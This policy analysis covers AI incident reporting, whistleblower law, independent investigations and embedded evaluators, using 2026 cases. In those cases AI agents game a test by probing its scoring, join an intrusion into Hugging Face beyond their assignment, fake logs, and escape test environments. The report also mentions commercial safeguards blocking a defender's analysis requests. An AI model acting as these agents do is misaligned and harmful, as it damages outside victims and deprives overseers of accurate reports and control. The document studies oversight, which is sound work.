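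The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe that, not proof, and the older law would then protect her even if she works outside the safety team. The company could argue that its managers didn't know about the error and made the claim in good faith. That might save it from a penalty, but it wouldn't by itself make her belief unreasonable. If she first told her supervisor in writing, which the law also protects, and the company then repeated the claim in its next card, it would find this defence harder to use.

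| Version of the case | Protection in California | Protected recipients |
|---|---|---|
| She works outside the safety team, and the claim about monitoring appears misleading | Yes, under the older law | A government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| The claim appears misleading, and her job includes assessing the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, under both laws | The same people and agencies, including the attorney general and federal authorities |
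| The card omits the error but makes no claim that depends on it | Probably only if she is a covered employee and reasonably believes the error creates a catastrophic danger | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate |
| She is a contractor | Probably none | None |
| She tells only a journalist | None under these laws | None |

She could also write to the AI Office if the model is on the EU market. If the developer has signed the code of practice, its Model Report should probably have covered a fault that weakens monitoring, and officials could demand the training logs to check. But an engineer in San Francisco might struggle to enforce European protections against an American employer. Anonymity would protect her better, though perhaps not much if only three people at the company knew about the grader. US federal securities law would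 protect a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission if she reasonably believed that the card had misled investors, but no federal law specifically protects a report that the card misled the bank using the model as a coding agent.

### What Hugging Face could and could not know

Victims of an AI security incident can disclose it without the developer's permission. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, and the disclosure is detailed given that the company was still investigating. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI tools, then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It identified the systems the intruder had entered and the credentials the intruder had taken, found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts,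 and reported the attack to law enforcement.

Hugging Face suggested that the AI system behind the attack ran on either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were wrong, and few people outside OpenAI had any reason to know the main model existed. Police relying on Hugging Face's disclosure would have looked for a criminal when no criminal was involved.

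Only OpenAI could look up the agents' instructions, shut them down or search for other victims, so those steps had to wait until somebody connected the two companies.

Attribution also has legal consequences, because developers have the duty to report AI incidents. The AI Office has a separate complaint tool that lets people and companies report suspected violations of the AI Act, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. Hugging Face could have used it to describe the attack on July 16, but couldn't have named the company to investigate. A wrong guess could have led officials to investigate the developer of an open-weight model that wasn't involved.

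Safety measures at other developers slowed the investigation by the victim, Hugging Face. When it sent the attack records to commercial models for analysis, their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A hospital or a small charity might not have the hardware or the staff to do the same, and could remain unsure whether its intruder was an AI.

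GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to trace agents to their operators. An agent could simply give the websites it visits a label naming its developer. If the false murder tip had carried such a label, the Philadelphia police could have called Anthropic in July. Labels would be less reliable in a break-in, since an agent might omit the label or work through someone else's computer. Developers would also need to keep good records of their agents' outside connections and answer quickly when a victim asks whether an attack came from one of their agents.

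### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI published a 37-page report on the break-in on August 26, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

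METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the outside inquiry. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and excluded its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat from the inquiry's scope. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report.

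OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts with the original chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. At first, OpenAI had provided only about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators questioned how complete this set was, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader one. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted.

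OpenAI reported in July that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a test, but METR's inquiry found that they seemed more focused on learning how the test scored them. Faults in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible to complete as intended, and these agents looked for a way to cheat. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment. An official could therefore ask other developers whether their tests contain impossible tasks.

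The investigators acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. They estimated that their transcripts captured a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the main message board. No human could read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and could have lied without being caught.

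The report contains less about training. Earlier incidents during training were out of scope, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had been trained to work together in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests, but the investigators could not pursue this. The finding that training had rewarded similar cheating therefore comes only from OpenAI.

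*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* states that, apart from the removals it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. Its findings were also not flattering to the company. A commenter on the forum LessWrong therefore went too far in objecting that a report OpenAI could edit "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". But the investigators also acknowledged that, in some editorial decisions, they considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that.

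METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including how training gave rise to the model's motives. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. GovAI proposes making independent investigations compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. A regulator could then set the scope of each investigation and would have little reason to exclude the training runs.

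### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Investigators start work after something has gone wrong. Auditors might find a problem earlier, and Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. But developers replace their models every few months, so with only one audit a year, auditors could discover a training error after customers have switched to a newer model.

An alternative is to embed outside evaluators in a developer, with access to its staff, records and unreleased models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the work, but the facts support the argument, since the incident involved an internal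 research model that might never have become a finished product for outsiders to test.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify that level of access.

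More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, which METR and Redwood lacked in August. They say a developer should not own an evaluator, do other significant business with it or make its pay depend on its findings. They also want each developer to host several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous access, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating urgent concerns. It would start with how developers monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

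Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) would go further and involve governments. Their September paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They are concerned that AI systems could take over AI research and compress years of progress into months or less. The first signs of this would appear inside the companies developing AI.

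Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring standard reports, to officials and outside auditors, on:

- what share of research contributions comes from AI systems, and how fast models are improving
- how the company divides its research spending among people, experiments and the running of AI researchers
- how it decides to give internal AI systems a wider role, who oversees them and what incidents they have caused

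Governments could also require outsiders to test models before a developer uses them internally, or place auditors inside certain companies. The paper's precedents are the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. These requirements would apply mainly to the companies whose systems are best at AI research.

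This proposal would address the slowness of annual audits. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if AI systems took over all AI research and nothing else held them back, progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months. An annual audit would then cover as much progress as now takes a decade. They stress that the data behind this estimate is limited and that shortages of computing power might slow progress. This uncertainty is another reason to collect the reports, because much of the missing data exists only inside the companies.

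One objection to embedded auditors is that having access is not the same as having evidence (Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026). In the August inquiry, for example, three experts had 1,300 transcripts but had to rely on an unreliable model to read most of them. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A bank examiner can check a loan against established accounting rules, but nobody has an equally settled way to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions.

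Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that the new arrangements may "not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. Evaluators who work alongside the staff they assess may also become too sympathetic to them, which is partly why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its inspectors can stay at one plant. Giving more people access to unreleased models also increases the risk of leaks, although GovAI argues that working inside the company allows tighter security than sending sensitive material out.

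Outside evaluators that developers admit voluntarily would also risk retaliation if they alerted a government. According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 does not protect them from it. If an outside evaluator working with OpenAI told California's attorney general about a misleading system card, OpenAI might end the agreement and invite an organisation less likely to report problems. A legal requirement to admit auditors would make such retaliation harder, provided the developer could not choose the replacement.

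## Arguments for and against compulsory incident reporting

Employees, victims and outside investigators can provide some information about an incident, but the developer usually holds the rest. Developers must already report some incidents by law, so the debate is mainly about whether to widen these duties and what protection to offer developers in return.

### Why developers might stay silent

Developers often benefit from delaying disclosure. A developer that reports a break-in at once gives customers a reason to leave and officials a reason to investigate. If it waits, it may be able to announce the fault and the repair together. Arnold and Llerena note that companies may be reluctant to disclose serious events. Google said nothing about Gemini's break-ins for nearly two months, until a newspaper called.

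The best counterexample is from July, when Anthropic promptly disclosed break-ins that the victims might never have noticed. But Anthropic could have chosen not to disclose them. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists "No information found" for Google DeepMind's framework for reporting serious incidents.

A duty to report may also make companies more careful. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews reporting systems in nine US industries, cites a study of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. The study found that consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Companies that would have to admit a breach may have worked harder to prevent one.

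Silence about a fault also leaves other companies exposed to it. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles Airport after its crew misunderstood a clearance to descend, and everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

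The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, says that developers can warn each other privately. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement, signed in March 2025, under which Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum says the agreement has led to concrete safety improvements. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to the forum in July 2026, and Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI's public announcement. xAI and the Chinese developers were not part of the agreement.

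Some problems can be found only by comparing many reports. Hoefer argues that a body of reports would show which safeguards fail repeatedly and which alarming behaviour in tests rarely leads to harm. A developer can look for such patterns in its own incidents, but reports from several companies are needed to find out whether a fault comes from one company's training or from a method they all use.

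Officials also can't warn a hospital or question a developer about an incident they haven't heard of. The Frontier Model Forum replies that a duty to report doesn't give an agency the ability to respond. Services Australia, for example, took 12 days to ask OpenAI for details of the Medicare breach. This is a good reason to pay for staff who can read the reports, but a weak argument against requiring developers to submit them.

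### Errors, leaks, conflicting rules and politics

Early reports are often wrong. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume the developer has already found the root cause will produce premature, unreliable reports. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face break-in contained an error, but so did its email to Services Australia, even though OpenAI had spent four weeks preparing it. Wei and Heim suggest phased reports for the most severe incidents, much like those in the EU's code. Officials would have to treat the first notice as provisional.

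Incident reports can also help attackers. Wei and Heim note that sharing details of safety hazards is essential to learning from them, but that sharing details of security weaknesses carries risks. An account of how an agent escaped from its test environment contains both kinds of detail. A first notice could leave out how the agent escaped and give only the systems affected and what their owners should do. A government would still have to store the full account, and hackers have broken into government systems before.

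Companies also complain about having to satisfy several governments at once. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then overriding the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Duplication is already severe in cybersecurity, where Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal reporting requirements from 22 agencies. The three state AI laws, however, define reportable incidents almost identically, so a single form that all three states accepted would remove most of the extra work. The US Coast Guard already runs a centre that takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and other incidents, and passes each to the right agency.

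The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would override the three state laws on incident reporting, transparency and audits. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that nothing in the bill ties this override to the new federal duties. If a court struck down those duties, the override could survive, and developers would not have to report to either level of government.

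A government might also use reports for political ends, by leaking one about a company it dislikes or withholding one about an ally. Critics of the White House's growing hold over CAISSI, the federal testing centre, already fear that the White House could suppress inconvenient findings. Wei and Heim's research suggests sending reports to a body that doesn't regulate the industry. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates accidents but can't regulate, and is insulated from the political process. Such a body couldn't order a developer to fix anything, so a regulator would still need some of its findings.

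### Reporting in aviation, cybersecurity and data protection

After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked NASA to run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. It received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They may phone the reporter for details before they remove all names and destroy the original report.

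In February 2026, ASRS received 8,846 reports and issued 36 safety alerts, or one for every 246 reports. A small staff can handle this volume if it is very selective about which reports it processes fully. An old InvestigateWest article reported that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20% of them.

ASRS is voluntary, so opponents of compulsory reporting can cite it as well. But US airlines must also report certain accidents to the FAA, so ASRS supplements a compulsory system. Voluntary reporting has also failed in the rail industry, where only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined the Federal Railroad Administration's copy of ASRS, which NASA also ran.

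The comparison with AI is weak in several respects. Most ASRS reports come from individuals who want to protect their licences, whereas in AI the company decides what to report. Removing names would do little to disguise an AI developer, because there are only a handful of them, compared with many thousands of pilots. Wei and Heim add that AI developers compete in ways that discourage sharing, that their staff have almost no unions to help run such a programme, and that AI can cause harm in many industries at once.

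The US cyber reporting law of 2022, known as CIRCIA, is compulsory but still untested. It will require companies to report attacks on critical infrastructure within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA estimated in its 2024 proposal that the rule would cover 316,244 organisations and produce 210,525 reports over 11 years, at a total cost of $2.6 billion. That is about $12,000 per report, though the largest cost to industry would be reading and understanding the rule. If a company failed to report, CISA could request the information, then subpoena it and ask the attorney general to enforce the subpoena in court.

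Companies objected that the definition of an incident would flood CISA with low-impact reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final incident reporting rule, which went to the White House on October 1, 2026. It was still there in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA.

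CISA's new form collects details of attacks using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods that security staff already use. An AI agency would have no comparable vocabulary for an agent that misleads its overseers, so two developers might describe the same behaviour too differently for anyone to match their reports.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to report personal data breaches since 2018. As first adopted, it gave them 72 hours to notify the authorities, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk, and let them supply the details in stages. They also had to tell the people affected if the risk to them was high. Failing to notify could bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that organisations notify the authorities only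 of high-risk breaches and have 96 hours to do so, which suggests that it thought the original rule covered too many breaches.

Data protection shows that a short reporting deadline can work across a whole economy. But a company can usually tell fairly easily that it has lost customers' records, while it is harder to recognise that an AI agent has broken its limits, as OpenAI's experience in May showed.

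### GovAI's seven recommendations

Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI, a think tank, is the most complete proposal for changing the rules in the EU and US states. The table lists his recommendations beside the incidents of 2026 to show what each recommendation might have changed.

| Recommendation | What it might have changed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Officials might have heard about OpenAI's agents in late May |
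| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The EU's power over the Hugging Face break-in would have been clear |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Investigators could have examined OpenAI's training runs |
| Make agents easier to trace | Hugging Face might have known whom to call |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | A protected second copy could have exposed the agents' faked logs sooner |
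| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | Perhaps little in the Medicare case, since OpenAI said it waited in order to finish its investigation |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Other clients of the contractor Irregular could have had a warning in July |

The first and sixth are the most contested. Developers worry about the number of near misses they would have to report, and victims may worry about what they would lose under a safe harbour.

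### How many reports near misses would bring

Near misses are valuable because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. The Frontier Model Forum sees this abundance as a reason not to make reporting compulsory, arguing that overly broad definitions would obscure the reports that matter and that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better.

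A rough estimate shows what is at stake. Suppose that:

- six developers each carry out 100,000 runs a month in which an agent could reach outside systems
- one run in 23,500 leads to a control incident, which is the rate of break-ins that Anthropic found in its July review
- one control incident in 1,000 injures somebody
- there are either 20 or 300 near misses for each control incident
- an official spends 40 hours on each control incident and one hour on each near miss, and works 150 hours a month

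The six developers would then carry out 600,000 runs a month. Dividing by 23,500 gives about 26 control incidents.

| What developers must report | Reports per month | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries only | 0.03, or about one every three years | Almost none |
| All control incidents | 26 | 7 |
| Control incidents and near misses, at 20 to 1 | About 540 | 10 |
| Control incidents and near misses, at 300 to 1 | About 7,700 | 58 |

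Requiring reports of control incidents as well as injuries looks easily affordable. The cost of including near misses is harder to judge, because nobody knows the right ratio of near misses to incidents for AI. Even the highest estimate is fewer reports than ASRS received in February, but 58 specialists would be a lot for a centre with CAISSI's budget.

The estimate could easily be ten times too low, because Anthropic's rate covers only break-ins during one company's cybersecurity tests, and control incidents include many other kinds of event. If incidents were ten times as common as estimated, officials would receive about 260 reports a month, plus between 5,000 and 77,000 reports of near misses. At the top of that range, officials couldn't read each report individually.

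Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies aggregate many of their incident reports and file them periodically. If a firewall blocked an agent 1,000 times, the developer could report the attempts as one line in a monthly total. If an agent got past every barrier and was stopped only because an engineer happened to be watching, the developer should have to describe that case separately and soon. A small office could manage six monthly summaries and a few dozen detailed reports.

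The definition of a reportable incident would still need care, because companies exploit gaps. Some state data breach laws used to exempt encrypted data, and companies didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to Wei and Heim. An AI rule that exempted "contained" incidents could fail in the same way if developers decided what counted as contained.

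Compulsory reporting of near misses could also discourage developers from looking for them. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that a company has a reason to assess risks less if its findings create duties but the assessment itself is not required. A rule on near misses would therefore need to require a minimum level of monitoring, because otherwise developers that monitor less would appear safer by reporting fewer near misses.

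Voluntary reporting of near misses would be simpler, and Wei and Heim find that most such systems are voluntary. But there are only about six important developers, so if even one refused to take part, the reports would have a large gap. The case for compulsion is strongest for the escapes that came closest to causing harm and much weaker for the thousands of blocked attempts.

### How a safe harbour works

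A candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer warns that this information would be as useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors as to safety researchers. In other fields, fear of liability is among the most common reasons people don't report incidents. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law protected their reports from discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents.

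A safe harbour offers some protection in return for a prompt report. The idea isn't new to AI, as *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed one in 2024. Existing versions differ a great deal:

| | ASRS | CIRCIA | EU data breach rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule shields | The person who reports, from a fine or a suspended licence | The report, and documents written only to prepare it | Nothing, though a report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty |
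| From whom | The FAA | Courts and regulators | Nobody |
| Main conditions | A prompt report, an inadvertent violation and a clean record | A report that follows the law's requirements | None |
| What victims lose | The chance to learn who reported the problem | The report as evidence | Nothing |

The details of an incident matter most to its victims. Suppose a monitor raises an alert about a developer's agent on a Friday, and an engineer dismisses it. The following Monday, the agent deletes a payroll company's database. On Wednesday, the developer sends the government a report that admits all this.

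Suppose also that the report had the protections that CIRCIA gives in Title 6 of the U.S. Code. The payroll company could still sue over the lost data, but it couldn't use the report in court or demand the drafts. It could demand the alert, the engineer's messages and the agent's logs, because the developer didn't create those for the report. But it would have to find out that these records existed and reconstruct what happened itself, which would be slow and expensive.

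A regulator that knew about the incident only from the report couldn't use the report to fine the developer. If the payroll company complained and supplied its own evidence, the regulator could act on that evidence. The protection also has an exception for government bodies that expressly let companies meet those bodies' reporting rules by filing with CISA. Officials could use the report to investigate a crime arising from the incident.

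ASRS protects the person more fully but sets stricter conditions. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot:

1. broke the rule inadvertently
2. did not commit a crime, have an accident or show a lack of competence
3. has had no violation in the past five years
4. reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

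The developer in the payroll case would probably fail this test. The lost database resembles an accident, and dismissing the alert might count as a lack of competence. The five-year condition also suits pilots better than developers. A careful pilot can go a whole career without a violation, but a company that does a million runs a year may not go even one year. After its first violation, it would have no protection for five years and little reason to be candid. A better rule would withdraw protection when a developer repeats a fault it had promised to fix.

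A different weakness of CIRCIA's model is that Congress designed it for the victims of attacks, whereas an AI developer would often be reporting harm its own product had done to others. The legal protection could also lead a company to put its frank analysis only in the protected report and write down as little as possible elsewhere. Wei and Heim note that firms already keep less documentation when they fear litigation. Specifying what developers must preserve, as Kara recommends, would make a safe harbour much less risky for the people harmed.

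A fair pilot of legal protection for developers that report incidents would shield the report itself and reduce fines for the incident, but leave compensation unchanged. To qualify, a developer would have to report within 72 hours, tell the victims, preserve its logs and fix the problem. It would lose the protection if it lied or left out something important. This would be narrower than the 12-month cap on regulatory liability that the White House task force urged in November. It still might not speed up reporting much, because no statute can shield a company from bad publicity.

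### Open models and agents outside the frontier companies

Nearly all of these proposals concern the few companies that train the most capable models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo on New York's RAISE Act (Matias and Zhang, 2026), argues that this focus misses much of the danger. The law decides whom to cover largely by the resources used to train a model. Matias and Zhang would instead consider how independently a system acts, where it is deployed and which tools it can use. By that test, a modest model that can move a hospital's money or change its records deserves more attention than a stronger one that only answers questions.

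In a June 2026 experiment, University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to the next. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. Open-weight models can also escape their restrictions without help from an attacker. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, though it didn't enter anyone else's systems.

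Developers of open-weight models often can't see what happens to copies of their models, so Matias and Zhang want reports from all companies that adapt, sell or use them. They also want common standards for describing and analysing incidents, cheaper ways to report, and rules on conflicts of interest. They warn that reinforcement learning can reward a model for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. A small company that asked its own agent to explain an incident might therefore unknowingly pass on a false account.

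Evidence from other fields supports collecting reports from more people. The FAA's reporting systems capture an estimated 91% of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife, partly because several groups report them. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and add details to another 7%. But consumers rarely report problems to the government. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the seller or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a public authority. Requiring the companies that sell AI agents to report incidents would therefore capture more incidents than a government hotline would.

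A reporting duty that extended beyond frontier developers would be much harder to enforce. Meta's agent system Muse reached more than four million users soon after its launch in September, and officials couldn't handle reports of every near miss among that many users. The GDPR bases its reporting duty on what happened rather than on the size of the organisation, which suggests a workable division. Frontier developers could report control incidents and the closest near misses, while everyone else who runs agents commercially would report only serious harm. These rules would still miss a criminal's worm, because the criminal wouldn't report it and the model's developer might never know about it, so the first warning would have to come from the owners of the infected computers.
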